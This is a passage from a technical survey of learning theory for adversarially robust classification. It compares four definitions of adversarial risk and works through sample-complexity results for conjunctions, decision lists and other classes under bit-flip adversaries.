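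Their result does not remove the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues found. Morris and colleagues describe it as a conflict among linear classifiers and suggest that richer classes avoid it, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier. The strong feature takes only two values, so the data lack the kind of density that Morris and colleagues assume. Their bound also limits how far the boundary moves but not how many inputs it crosses. In the example with 10,000 weak features, 99.9% of inputs lie within the adversary's reach of the averaging classifier's boundary, so a boundary shift of that size could change almost every answer. With finite data, the number of examples they require grows at least like (1/ε)^(1.5n) for inputs with n features, which is 10¹⁵ for ε = 0.1 and ten features.

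Choosing carefully among classifiers with the same adversarial risk is a more practical way to reduce the loss. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example with inputs between −1 and 1. The 10% with label 0 are uniform between −1/4 and 1/4, the 90% with label 1 are uniform over the rest, and the budget is 1/8.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball risk |
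|---|---|---|
| The target | 0 | 20% |
| Always 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 between −1/8 and 1/8, otherwise 1 | 5% | 10% |

The lowest possible constant-in-the-ball risk is 10%. Two of these classifiers reach it, but one makes half as many ordinary errors as the other. Robustness to a fixed budget therefore lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points here, not 10.

### Letting the radius vary from point to point

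Label-preserving risk keeps a fixed budget and ignores some of the alterations within it. Another approach is to change the budget itself, so that a classifier has to be stable over a wide area where the classes are far apart and over a small area where they are close. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the problem with four equally likely points:

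| Point | Label | Distance to the nearest point with the other label |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 |

If the fixed radius exceeds 0.1, the balls on the left overlap. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal at a radius of 0.1, even though it passes within 0.1 of the point (1, 0.9), which a better boundary could protect up to a distance of 0.55. With a larger radius, a constant classifier can again score better than the accurate one.

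Chowdhury and Urner therefore tie the radius to a particular Bayes optimal classifier, which they call margin-canonical. Where the distribution produces inputs, it gives the more probable label. Elsewhere, it gives the label of the nearest region that has them. A hypothesis fails at x if it gets the label wrong, or if it is not constant on the largest ball around x on which the margin-canonical classifier is constant. The margin-canonical classifier fails only where it makes an ordinary error, so this definition creates no conflict between accuracy and robustness. The 2022 version is titled *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, in reply to Tsipras and colleagues.

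Chowdhury and Urner concede that this is "not technically a valid loss function", because it depends on a classifier that the learner doesn't know. Their estimate from data uses distances between labelled examples:

1. For each example, find the distance to the nearest example with a different label.
2. Multiply this distance by a constant c of at most 1/2 to get the example's radius. Balls with different labels then cannot overlap.
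3. Count the example as a failure if h does not give its label throughout its ball. In practice, test h at random points in the ball.

The same random points, labeled like the examples they came from, can serve as extra training data. When every input has a definite label, Chowdhury and Urner prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point in the enlarged sample still reaches any desired ordinary error, given enough examples. The number of examples required includes the factor (3√n/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of features and r is a radius small enough that few inputs lie that close to the boundary. For r = 0.1, the factor is 1,800 with two features and about 6 × 10¹⁹ with ten. The theorem bounds only ordinary error, so it does not show that the extra points make the classifier robust.

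Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently arrived at essentially the same ideal classifier, which they call the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier, and proved more about robustness. They replace the ball around each input x with a region containing all points that are closer to x than to any possible input with the opposite label. In the four-point example, the region around (1, 0.9) includes the point (1, −10), because no input with label 1 is closer to that point, whereas the largest safe ball has radius 0.55.

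They prove that the ideal classifier is right throughout these regions exactly as often as the Bayes optimal classifier is right on unaltered inputs. They also prove that no classifier can match this accuracy while being robust on strictly larger regions around every input. A classifier can match it with larger regions around some inputs if it has smaller regions around others.

A learning method is "neighborhood consistent" if, as the sample grows, its accuracy throughout slightly shrunken versions of these regions approaches the accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri establish the following for simple methods:

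- Voting among the k nearest examples is neighborhood consistent if k grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size while remaining a vanishing share of it. If k grows no faster than the logarithm, the method can fail.
- Kernel classifiers, which weight every example by its closeness, are neighborhood consistent if the weights fall off fast enough with distance and the width of the weighting shrinks slowly enough.
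- Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and vote within each, can fail, because an empty cell has no meaningful label even when it lies inside some input's region.

For ordinary accuracy, k can grow arbitrarily slowly, because a few places where the nearest examples have misleading labels barely affect the average. But a single such place causes a robust error at every input whose perturbation region contains it. A large sample has many separate groups of neighbours, so k must grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size for all of them to have the correct majority label.

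Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernel classifiers on artificial data with 20% of labels flipped, where the best possible accuracy is 80%. The classifier that met their conditions approached 80% accuracy throughout the regions, while the other did so only on unaltered inputs. Each measurement used only three trials of 20 test points. They could run this test because they had designed the data themselves, and they note that nobody can compute the regions for real data.

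Neural network training already uses a rougher form of this idea. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a method that takes a training image the network classifies correctly, finds an attack on it, and shrinks the attack by a fixed factor. If the weaker attack still causes a misclassification, the method treats the image as close to the decision boundary and trains on smaller perturbations of it. The perturbation size depends on the network's own boundary, not on the distance to another class.

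### Guarantees for single predictions

Another way round the unknown target is to give guarantees only where the sample already settles the label. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, do this for four definitions side by side:

- The "true label" loss is error-region risk for a single input.
- The "constrained adversary" loss is label-preserving risk for a single input.
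- The "stability" loss, despite its name, is constant-in-the-ball risk for a single input.
- The "incentive-aware" loss is like the stability loss, except that the adversary alters only inputs whose true label is 0. A loan applicant who already qualifies has no reason to falsify an application.

Only the stability and incentive-aware losses can always be evaluated on training data, because they need no labels for altered inputs.

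The learner of Balcan and colleagues receives a possibly altered input z and either abstains or returns a label with a radius. It guarantees that the label is correct under the chosen loss if the adversary moved the input by less than the radius and the target belongs to the class H. To find the radius, it takes every hypothesis in H that agrees with the whole sample and finds the region where they all give the same label.

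For example, suppose the inputs are numbers and the target outputs 1 from some threshold upwards. If the largest example with label 0 is 3 and the smallest with label 1 is 4, the threshold lies between them. All remaining hypotheses agree up to 3 and from 4 onwards. The learner then returns these radii:

| Loss | z = 2 | z = 3.5 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | unlimited | abstains | unlimited |
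| Constrained adversary | unlimited | abstains | unlimited |
| Stability | 1 | abstains | 1 |
| Incentive-aware | unlimited | abstains | 1 |

At z = 5, the label is certainly 1, so the true-label guarantee holds however far the adversary moved the input. Under the stability loss, the learner has to know the original input's label, which could be 0 if the adversary moved the input by more than 1. Under the incentive-aware loss, an input that has label 0 after the move cannot have started with label 1, so the guarantee at z = 2 is unlimited.

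Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give larger radii. The constrained-adversary loss is more lenient than the true-label loss, but the two have the same radii because the adversary may have left the input unchanged, so the learner still has to be certain of the label of z.

They also measure how many inputs keep a guarantee after an attack. The result covers linear classifiers and standardised data from a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. When the adversary can move an input by 0.05 and the remaining radius must be 0.05, the share of inputs that qualify is at least 90% for the true-label, constrained-adversary and incentive-aware losses and at least 80% for stability, in each case minus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

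Unlike a certificate from randomized smoothing, these guarantees cover correctness as well as stability, but they hold only under the assumption that the target belongs to H. Balcan and colleagues weaken this assumption for the constrained-adversary loss by requiring agreement among all hypotheses with at most a chosen error on the sample. They leave open how to compute the radii efficiently for neural networks.

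### An unknown reference and a real adversary

The most common objection to these definitions is that they are circular. The risk depends on the target or the Bayes optimal classifier, and a learner that knew either one could simply output it. Suggala and colleagues propose two ways to proceed, which they leave to future work. The learner could query the reference classifier directly, for instance by asking people, or it could substitute a "teacher", a network trained on plenty of related data. But the teacher may be fragile too. If a tiny change to the input fools both networks, the teacher's label changes and the attack doesn't count.

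In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) avoid the reference by estimating which changes are dangerous. They adopt the label-preserving definition, without subtracting ordinary errors, and point out that no fixed pixel budget matches it. In their example, noise, motion blur and a change of saturation leave a photograph of a rose hip recognisable even when some pixel values shift by 240 out of 255, but another change of the same size turns it into a different class. A budget large enough to include the harmless changes therefore also includes the harmful one.

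Their measure uses unsafe directions, in which a large enough step changes the true label. If the label changes after 10 units in some direction, an alteration that moves 4 units in that direction has a threat of 0.4. The threat of an alteration is the largest such value over all unsafe directions, so a large alteration that goes in none of them has a threat of 0. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues use the directions from each image to training images of other classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the measure separated harmless from harmful changes about as well as a leading neural network built to imitate human judgements of similarity, a kind of network that is itself vulnerable to attack.

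Estimates from training data can still be wrong where examples are sparse. In the four-point example, the data are consistent with a true boundary at height 1.8 on the right-hand side. The ball of radius 0.55 around (1, 2) would then include points whose true label is 0, and training on them would teach the classifier errors.

The other objection is that an attacker may have a fixed budget. Attackers don't hold back when an input is near the boundary, and a classifier with an adversarial risk of 0 can still give them the output they want. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri can reply that robustness on larger regions around every input always reduces accuracy. That is true, but the operator of a system may prefer to accept the loss. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, the label is chosen before the features, so shifting the weak features by 0.06 does not change it. The Bayes optimal classifier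 correctly classifies about 99.95% of unaltered inputs and 0.6% of altered ones, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature correctly classifies about 95% of both. Once the attacker alters more than about 5% of inputs, the classifier that uses only the strong feature makes fewer errors.

Suggala and colleagues have the better argument when the label depends on the altered input, as when someone redraws a 3 as an 8. But if the label is a fact about where the input came from, such as whether an employee did the work, altering the input doesn't change the label. Judging errors against a Bayes optimal classifier then leaves out errors that still harm the operator.

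## Monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution: four definitions, four answers

So far we have mostly used the four definitions to score an existing classifier. The choice of definition also affects whether a learner can find a good classifier. The simplest way to see this is to change only the definition.

The target is a monotone conjunction of k of the n bits, and all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely. The learner receives random examples with correct labels, and the adversary may flip up to ρ bits of each test input. The learner succeeds if, for every target, its hypothesis has risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It may use a number of examples polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The worked numbers are for n = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and logarithms are base 2.

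Much of what follows rests on one property of FIND-S: its hypothesis outputs 1 only where the target does.

### Error-region risk: learnable up to about log n flips

Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that FIND-S succeeds under error-region risk if the budget is at most a fixed multiple of log n. Their proof treats short and long targets separately. The version below is for the uniform distribution, where the constants are simpler.

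FIND-S recovers short targets exactly. A superfluous variable stays in the hypothesis only if its bit is 1 in every positive example. A random example is positive and has a 0 in that position with probability 2^(−(k+1)). The variable therefore survives m examples with probability

(1 − 2^(−(k+1)))^m ≤ e^(−m/2^(k+1))

There are at most n superfluous variables, so the chance that any of them survives is at most δ once

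m ≥ 2^(k+1) · ln(n/δ)

The hypothesis then equals the target, so its error-region risk is 0 for every budget. The formula gives about 3,900 examples for eight variables and about 7,800 for nine. This fits the earlier experiment, in which FIND-S found every target of up to eight variables with 7,232 examples.

When the target is long, the adversary rarely succeeds, whatever FIND-S has learned. The hypothesis and the target can disagree only at strings where the target outputs 1, so the adversary must change every target bit that is 0 in the input to 1. On average, half of the k target bits are 0, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at most a quarter of them are 0 is no more than e^(−k/8). If k is at least 4ρ and at least 8 · ln(1/ε), the adversary therefore succeeds on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

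Now let K be the larger of 4ρ and 8 · ln(1/ε). Targets with more than K variables are safe without any data, and 2^(K+1) · ln(n/δ) examples are enough to recover all the others exactly. For ρ = log n, the total is

2 · max(n⁴, (1/ε)^5.5) · ln(n/δ)

which is polynomial. A budget of 2 · log n would replace n⁴ with n⁸, and so on for any fixed multiple.

A polynomial sample bound can still be large. With 100 bits and six flips, just below log 100, an exact count shows that targets of 25 or more variables are safe. Recovering every target of up to 24 variables takes at most about 255 million examples, compared with at most 7,232 for ordinary learning.

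The theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues also covers log-Lipschitz distributions, in which bits may depend on each other to a limited extent. The exponent grows as the distribution becomes less even. If flipping one bit can double a string's probability, n⁴ becomes about n^9.5.

### Why a larger budget needs exponentially more examples

If the budget grows faster than every multiple of log n, for example as (log n)² or √n, no learner succeeds with polynomially many examples. The proof uses two targets that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose the adversary may flip 10 bits, and let c₁ be the conjunction of the first 20 bits and c₂ the conjunction of the next 20.

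1. Each conjunction outputs 1 on about one string in a million. In a sample of 100,000 examples, both output 0 on every example with probability (1 − 2^(−20))^200,000, or about 0.83. The learner then sees the same data whichever of the two is the target.
2. The adversary can turn an input into a string where c₁ and c₂ disagree if at most 10 of the first 20 bits are 0, or at most 10 of the next 20. Each condition holds for 59% of inputs, so at least one of them holds for 83%. This is the error-region risk of c₁ and c₂ against each other. (The two figures of 83% are a coincidence.)
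3. At any string where c₁ and c₂ disagree, a hypothesis h must be wrong about one of them. The risk of h against c₁ plus its risk against c₂ is therefore at least 83%.
4. If a coin toss decides which conjunction is the target, the learner's expected risk is at least 0.83 · 0.83/2, or about 34%.

A learner with a risk of at most 1% in 95% of cases, as required, would have an expected risk below 6%. So 100,000 examples are not enough for any learner, however much computing power it has. Yet the always-0 function, which needs no data, has an ordinary error of one in a million against either target.

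Hard targets are also not rare. If c₁ and c₂ are a random pair of 20-variable conjunctions with no variable in common, each is equally likely to be any 20-variable conjunction, so 34% is also a lower bound on the average over all such targets.

In general, the two conjunctions have 2ρ variables each, and a learner needs about 4^ρ examples to have a good chance of seeing a positive one. For ρ = log n this is n², but if ρ grows faster than every multiple of log n, it exceeds every polynomial in n. Gourdeau and colleagues use more cautious estimates at each step, including a lower bound of just under 1/2 on the risk in step 2, and still show that every learner has an expected risk above 0.1.

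Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, turned this into an explicit bound. For any constant κ below 2 and large enough n, a learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples when the adversary can flip ρ bits. With κ = 1.7, the argument holds for budgets of six flips or more, and the bound is about 131,000 examples for 10 flips, 17 billion for 20 and 2 × 10¹⁵ for 30. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number of examples proportional to n, which the bound exceeds once the budget is more than about half of log n.

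This growth rate is close to the true one. The positive result's requirement that k ≥ 4ρ is stricter than necessary. For a fixed ε, targets are already safe at 2ρ variables plus a term proportional to √ρ, so FIND-S needs at most about 4^ρ examples, times factors that grow much more slowly. (This refinement is a direct calculation, not a result from a paper.) The upper and lower bounds are still far apart at particular values. For 10 flips on 100 bits, 100,000 examples are too few and about 260 billion are certainly enough.

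### An earlier bound that covers more classes

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, had already shown that error-region risk can make learning exponentially harder. If the adversary can flip up to ρ of the n bits in a string, and ρ is a vanishing share of n, the learner needs at least 2^(C·ρ²/n) examples for some constant C > 0. The proof starts with two targets that differ on fewer than one input in 100m. A sample of m examples almost always contains no input on which they differ, so for one of the targets the learner's ordinary error is at least on the order of 1/m nearly half the time. By concentration of measure, the adversary can then reach this error region from 99% of inputs by flipping on the order of √(n · ln m) bits. To withstand ρ flips, the learner needs enough examples that this number exceeds ρ.

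For conjunctions, the bound of Diochnos and colleagues is much weaker than the 2022 bound of 2^(κρ). With n = 10,000 and ρ = 100, the exponent ρ²/n in their bound is 1, while the 2022 bound with κ = 1.7 is 2^170. Their bound becomes superpolynomial only when the budget ρ is somewhat larger than √n.

The difference comes from the shape of the error region. A general theorem has to cover Hamming balls, which expand as slowly as possible, but reaching the strings that satisfy a conjunction takes far fewer flips.

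The earlier bound covers many more problems, though, including halfspaces (linear classifiers) with normally distributed inputs. It applies to any class that contains pairs of targets at every small distance from each other, and to many distributions. It also rules out weaker guarantees, since without enough examples a learner cannot even keep the risk below 90% with probability 51%. For halfspaces through the origin, the learner fails in this way on at least half of all targets. Diochnos and colleagues asked at exactly what budget the number of examples stops being polynomial. For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, that budget is of the order of log n.

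### Constant-in-the-ball risk: a floor that no amount of data can lower

Under constant-in-the-ball risk and the uniform distribution, no function has lower risk than always-0 for any budget of at least 1, so the obstacle is not a lack of examples. The following proof is a direct calculation and does not come from a paper.

Suppose the target has k variables. Pair each positive string x with the string x′ that differs from it only in the first target bit. The true label of x′ is 0, and each of the two strings lies in the other's ball. Now take any hypothesis h and look at its answer at x:

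- If h(x) = 0, the input x fails, because its own label is 1.
- If h(x) = 1, the input x′ fails, because the adversary can turn it into x and its original label is 0.

At least one string in every pair therefore fails. No two pairs share a string, and there is one pair for each positive string, so the risk of h is at least the fraction of strings that are positive, 2^(−k). The always-0 function fails only on positive inputs, so its risk is exactly 2^(−k). The three-bit example is the case k = 3, where the lowest possible risk is 1/8.

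This lower bound on risk applies even to a learner that knows the target. It is 50% for a one-variable target and at least 1/64, or about 1.6%, for targets of up to six variables. So no number of examples lets a learner reach 1% risk on every target, even when the adversary can flip only one bit.

Under the uniform distribution, a learner can still meet the agnostic guarantee without looking at any data, because the always-0 function is at least as good as every conjunction, whatever the target. Hanneke and Shaeiri's general theorem gives an upper bound of about a million examples for this class, up to a constant factor, since the class has VC dimension 99 on 100 bits. The bound is this large because the theorem has to cover every distribution.

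More data can increase the constant-in-the-ball risk. For a target of eight variables, FIND-S starts with the conjunction of all 100 variables, which almost never outputs 1. This hypothesis has a risk of about 1/256, or 0.4%, against one flip. After 7,232 examples, FIND-S has almost certainly found the target, whose risk against one flip is 9/256, or 3.5%. The target's risk rises to 36% against three flips and 100% against eight, while the starting hypothesis stays at about 0.4%.

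### Prediction-change risk: nothing to learn

By this measure alone, a learner can simply output a constant function, whatever the budget.

Keeping prediction-change risk small is harder if the ordinary error must be small too. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a learner that controls both for real-valued inputs drawn from a well-behaved class of distributions that includes the bell curve. Its hypothesis has ordinary error within a constant multiple of ε of the best halfspace's error, and prediction-change risk at most proportional to the adversary's radius r. The number of examples is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent grows roughly like 1/ε².

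Bit strings do not allow this, because an adversary that can change anything can flip at least one whole bit. Suppose the target has at most six variables and the learner wants both the ordinary error and the prediction-change risk to be at most 1%. By a direct calculation, this is impossible:

1. At least 1/64 of all strings are positive, so an error of at most 1% means that h outputs 1 on at least 36% of the positive strings.
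2. Each positive string has k neighbours in which exactly one target bit is off. Their true label is 0, and no two positive strings share such a neighbour.
3. Wherever h outputs 1 on the positive string, it must either output 1 on the neighbour too, which is an ordinary error, or change its prediction between the two.
4. The ordinary error and the prediction-change risk therefore add up to at least 0.36 · k/2^k, which is more than 3% for every k from 1 to 6.

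When the target has seven or more variables, the always-0 function meets both requirements, since its ordinary error is at most 1/128. So at this level of accuracy, the combined requirement is either impossible to meet or can be met without any data, depending on the length of the target.

### Label-preserving risk: learnable for every budget

Under label-preserving risk, FIND-S succeeds even against an adversary that can flip all n bits. This also follows from a direct calculation, which again uses the fact that the hypothesis h outputs 1 only where the target does.

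- If the true label of x is 0, the adversary may only move to strings whose true label is also 0. The hypothesis outputs 0 on all of them, so x cannot fail.
- If the true label of x is 1, the adversary has to leave the target's variables switched on. It can still switch off a superfluous variable if h contains one, and h then wrongly outputs 0.

For any budget of at least 1, the risk is therefore 0 if h equals the target and 2^(−k) otherwise. If 2^(−k) is at most ε, the learner has succeeded already. Otherwise, 2^k is less than 1/ε, and the earlier formula for exact recovery shows that FIND-S finds the target with probability at least 1 − δ once

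m ≥ (2/ε) · ln(n/δ)

For n = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,520 examples. Since label-preserving risk is never lower than ordinary error, the same number is enough for ordinary learning under the uniform distribution. The figure of 7,232 is higher because it has to hold for every distribution.

The budget does not appear in the formula, although it determines the outcome under error-region risk. The impossibility proof fails at its third step under label-preserving risk. Take a string z where c₁ outputs 0 and c₂ outputs 1. A hypothesis that outputs 0 at z is wrong if c₂ is the target, but the error counts only if the original input also had label 1 under c₂, which almost no input does. The always-0 function therefore has a risk of about one in a million against either conjunction, so the learner doesn't need to know which is the target.

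However, high accuracy alone does not give a low label-preserving risk. Suppose the target has 20 variables and a learner outputs a conjunction of only eight, as the Swapping Algorithm does. Its ordinary error is about 0.4%. With four flips, an adversary can set all eight of the hypothesis's variables to 1 for about 64% of inputs, almost always without making the target true. The hypothesis then outputs 1 where the true label is still 0, so its label-preserving risk is also about 64%. FIND-S avoids this because it errs only by outputting 0 where the true label is 1, not because it is more accurate.

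### The four answers side by side

The numbers in the last column are for 100 bits and 10 flips, with a risk of at most 1% and a confidence of 95%.

| Definition | Can a learner reach a low risk for every target? | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error-region | Yes, if the budget is at most a fixed multiple of log n. Not with polynomially many examples if it grows faster. | More than 100,000. About 260 billion are enough. |
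| Constant-in-the-ball | No, for any budget of at least 1. The lowest possible risk is 2^(−k). | No number is enough. Matching the best hypothesis takes none. |
| Prediction-change | Yes, for every budget, with a constant function. | None |
| Label-preserving | Yes, for every budget, with FIND-S. | About 1,520 are enough. |

### Decision lists and other classes

The log n threshold under error-region risk also holds for richer classes, including decision lists, whose rules may each test several bits. In 2021 Gourdeau and colleagues proved that lists with one-bit or two-bit rules can be learned against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. They proved the same for longer rules, up to a fixed length t, if no rule requires a bit to be 0. In 2022 Gourdeau and colleagues removed this condition.

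A larger budget is impossible for decision lists and halfspaces too, because both classes contain the monotone conjunctions. For example, x1 AND x2 is the decision list "if x1 is 0, output 0; otherwise, if x2 is 0, output 0; otherwise, output 1". The lower bound of 2^(κρ) examples therefore applies to both classes.

The 2022 proof starts with an ordinary learner and shows that a small enough ordinary error guarantees a small error-region risk. It divides the inputs where the hypothesis and the target disagree according to which rule applies in each list. Each group consists of the strings that satisfy a set of clauses, such as "x1 is 0 or x4 is 1", with at most t bits in each. There are then two cases:

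- If many of the clauses have no bits in common, a typical input violates a constant share of them. An adversary with log n flips cannot repair them all, so it rarely reaches the group.
- If only a few clauses have no bits in common, the proof fixes the values of all the bits in them. Every other clause contains at least one of these bits and so becomes shorter. The proof then repeats the argument with clauses of at most t − 1 bits, once for each way of fixing the values.

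Under the uniform distribution, this takes a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε, with a degree of the order of 8^t · 4^(t²), which is 32 for one-bit rules and 16,384 for two-bit rules. The method for lists that never require a 0 has a degree of the order of only 4t². Gourdeau and colleagues point out that their lower bound depends on neither t nor ε, so it does not show whether such large exponents are necessary.

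Some classes can be robustly learned whatever the adversary's budget. Besides the parity functions, one example is the class of majority functions, which output the more common value among a chosen odd number of bits. Each chosen bit agrees with the label in more than half of examples (at least 54% when n = 100), while each of the other bits agrees in exactly half. Gourdeau shows that, under the uniform distribution, a number of examples proportional to n · log(n/δ) is enough to identify all the chosen bits. The hypothesis is then exactly right, so no adversary can find an error.

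### Does every learnable class withstand log n flips?

In every class that Gourdeau and colleagues examined, an ordinary learner with a small enough error was also robust to log n flips. In 2021 they asked whether every algorithm that learns a class efficiently in the ordinary sense also learns it robustly against log n flips under the uniform distribution. They repeated the question in 2022 and suggested studying halfspaces next. Halfspaces include both the conjunctions, whose threshold is log n, and the majority functions, which have no threshold.

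The case of halfspaces still appears to be open. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, study the same class and distribution, but their adversary corrupts part of the training data and leaves the test inputs alone. The 2025 work on log-concave distributions doesn't settle the question either, because it bounds changes in prediction on real-valued inputs.

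For classes in general, the answer is no. The counterexample is a direct calculation, not a result from a paper. It uses a Hamming code, a set of 127-bit strings called codewords, chosen so that every other 127-bit string is one bit flip away from a codeword. One string in 128 is a codeword.

Let the inputs have 1,270 bits, divided into ten blocks of 127, and let the function c output 1 if all ten blocks are codewords. The class contains only c and the always-0 function, so it is very easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Under the uniform distribution, c outputs 1 with probability 2^(−70), or about 10^(−21), so no realistic sample contains a positive example. But an adversary who can flip ten bits, slightly fewer than log 1,270, can turn every block of any input into a codeword. Each function therefore has an error-region risk of 1 when the other is the target. By the same argument as for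 the two conjunctions, every learner has an expected risk of about 1/2 or more against one of them.

The construction works for arbitrarily long inputs. With r blocks of 2^r − 1 bits each, r flips are always enough, and r is less than log n. The probability that c outputs 1 is 2^(−r²), which falls faster than any polynomial in 1/n. The class has a VC dimension of 1, so a small VC dimension does not guarantee that a class is robust to log n flips.

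Gourdeau suggested that a positive answer might depend on the way well-behaved sets of strings expand. The code shows why some such condition is necessary, because its codewords are spread so evenly that a few flips can turn any string into a codeword. Under the other three definitions, a learner can learn this class without any data by outputting the always-0 function, which has a risk of at most 2^(−70).

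## What the learner must know beyond its sample

Under the uniform distribution, every string has some chance of appearing in the sample. Ordinary PAC learning doesn't need this assumption, because its guarantees hold for every distribution. Montasser and colleagues' theorem that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable under constant-in-the-ball risk also holds for every distribution. But for error-region risk, Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the inputs can come from any distribution, an adversary who flips a single bit defeats every efficient learner for almost every class.

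### Two functions that no sample can separate

Their simplest example uses the functions x1 and x2, which copy the first and second bits of the input. Suppose these bits always agree, so that every natural input starts with 00 or 11, each half the time. Then x1 and x2 give every natural input the same label, so a learner can output either one and have an ordinary error of 0, whichever is the target.

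Flipping one bit turns 00 or 11 into 10 or 01, where the two functions disagree. The sample contains neither 10 nor 01, but the hypothesis must still label both. The table gives the adversarial risk for each pair of labels, assuming the hypothesis is right on all natural inputs. The label-preserving columns are a direct calculation and do not come from a paper.

| Answer at 10 | Answer at 01 | Error-region risk if the target is x1 | If it is x2 | Label-preserving risk if the target is x1 | If it is x2 |
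|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The adversary can reach both 10 and 01 from every input, so a wrong answer on either one gives an error-region risk of 1. Compromises such as x1 AND x2 (the third row) are wrong whichever function is the target. If a coin toss decides the target, every learner has an expected risk of at least 1/2, however many examples it sees.

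Label-preserving risk also averages at least 1/2 here. Both functions are monotone conjunctions, so no algorithm learns this class for every distribution under label-preserving risk either. Under the uniform distribution, FIND-S learns the class against any budget.

Under constant-in-the-ball risk, x1 and x2 each have a risk of 1, even when that function is the target, and no function has a risk below 1/2. The theorem of Montasser and colleagues still holds, but it guarantees only a risk close to the best in the class, which here is at least 1/2.

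The difference between the definitions is clearer if the distribution always produces the string of all zeros. The label is then always 0, and the always-0 function has a risk of 0 under every definition except error-region risk. Under error-region risk, the hypothesis must still output 1 on the input 10 if the target is x1 and 0 if it is x2, so the expected risk is again at least 1/2.

Gourdeau raises an objection to examples like the one with two equal bits. If one feature is a copy of another, an input in which they differ may be meaningless, and it may be unfair to expect a learner to classify it correctly. The objection is reasonable if a database stores the same fact twice, but weaker if the two features merely happen to agree in the data and an attacker can change one of them.

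### Why almost every class fails

The general theorem rests on a triangle inequality. For any functions c₁, c₂ and h,

error-region risk of c₁ against c₂ ≤ risk of h against c₁ + risk of h against c₂

The lower bound for conjunctions relied on the same fact, that wherever c₁ and c₂ disagree, h must disagree with at least one of them. Constant-in-the-ball risk does not satisfy such an inequality. In the three-bit example, the target has risk 1/2 against itself, while the always-0 function has risk only 1/8 against the target, and 1/8 + 1/8 is less than 1/2.

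Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if, for each input length, it has at most two functions and these differ on every string. The two constant functions are an example. One labelled example identifies the target in a trivial class. For every other class, the proof builds a bad distribution:

1. Choose two functions c₁ and c₂ in the class that agree on some strings and disagree on others. Walk from a string where they agree to one where they disagree, flipping one bit at a time. At some step the walk goes from a string z where they agree to a neighbour where they disagree.
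2. Let each bit that c₁ or c₂ depends on equal the corresponding bit of z with probability 1 − η, where η is tiny. Let all other bits be fair coin tosses.
3. With a tiny η, the relevant bits match z in every example of a polynomial-size sample with at least constant probability. The sample then looks the same whichever function is the target.
4. Most test inputs also match z in these bits, so one flip takes them to a string where c₁ and c₂ disagree. By the triangle inequality, the learner has a high risk against at least one of the two.

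For example, suppose the functions depend on 100 bits, η is one in a billion and the learner has a million examples. All 100 million relevant bits in the sample match z with probability about 0.90. The learner's expected risk is therefore at least about 45%.

This distribution gives every string a positive probability, so in principle a large enough sample would distinguish the two functions. Gourdeau notes that if the distribution never produces the informative strings, as with x1 and x2, no amount of data helps. Neither kind of distribution is log-Lipschitz. In the numerical example, flipping one relevant bit changes a string's probability by a factor of about a billion. The theorem is therefore consistent with the positive results for log-Lipschitz distributions.

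### Why sample inflation breaks down

The proof of the VC theorem for constant-in-the-ball risk adds every permitted alteration of each example to the sample, with the original's label. That definition of risk makes the added labels correct. Under error-region risk, however, the correct label of an altered string z is c(z), which the learner doesn't know.

If every data point is 00, inflation adds 10 and 01 with label 0. A learner that fits the inflated sample perfectly might return x1 AND x2, which has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0 but an error-region risk of 1, whether the target is x1 or x2. Gourdeau and colleagues point out in their 2021 version that the results for VC classes therefore do not carry over to error-region risk. The failure occurs even though the class containing only x1 and x2 has a VC dimension of 1.

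In constant-in-the-ball learning, the learner must know which alterations the adversary can make, since these determine what to add to the sample. Under error-region risk, it must also know the labels of the altered inputs.

### Asking for the label of a nearby string

The obvious remedy is to let the learner ask for labels. Under the local membership query model, which Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade introduced in 2013, the learner can ask for the true label of any string within a chosen distance of an example. The distance is limited to avoid a problem that Baum and Lang found in 1992, when people asked to label handwritten characters made up by a learning algorithm often found them meaningless.

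A single query for the label of 10 settles the choice between x1 and x2, because that label is 1 under x1 and 0 under x2. But Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues proved in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning* (2022) that such queries do not raise the adversarial budget a learner can tolerate for conjunctions under the uniform distribution. Unlike monotone conjunctions, theirs may require some bits to be 0.

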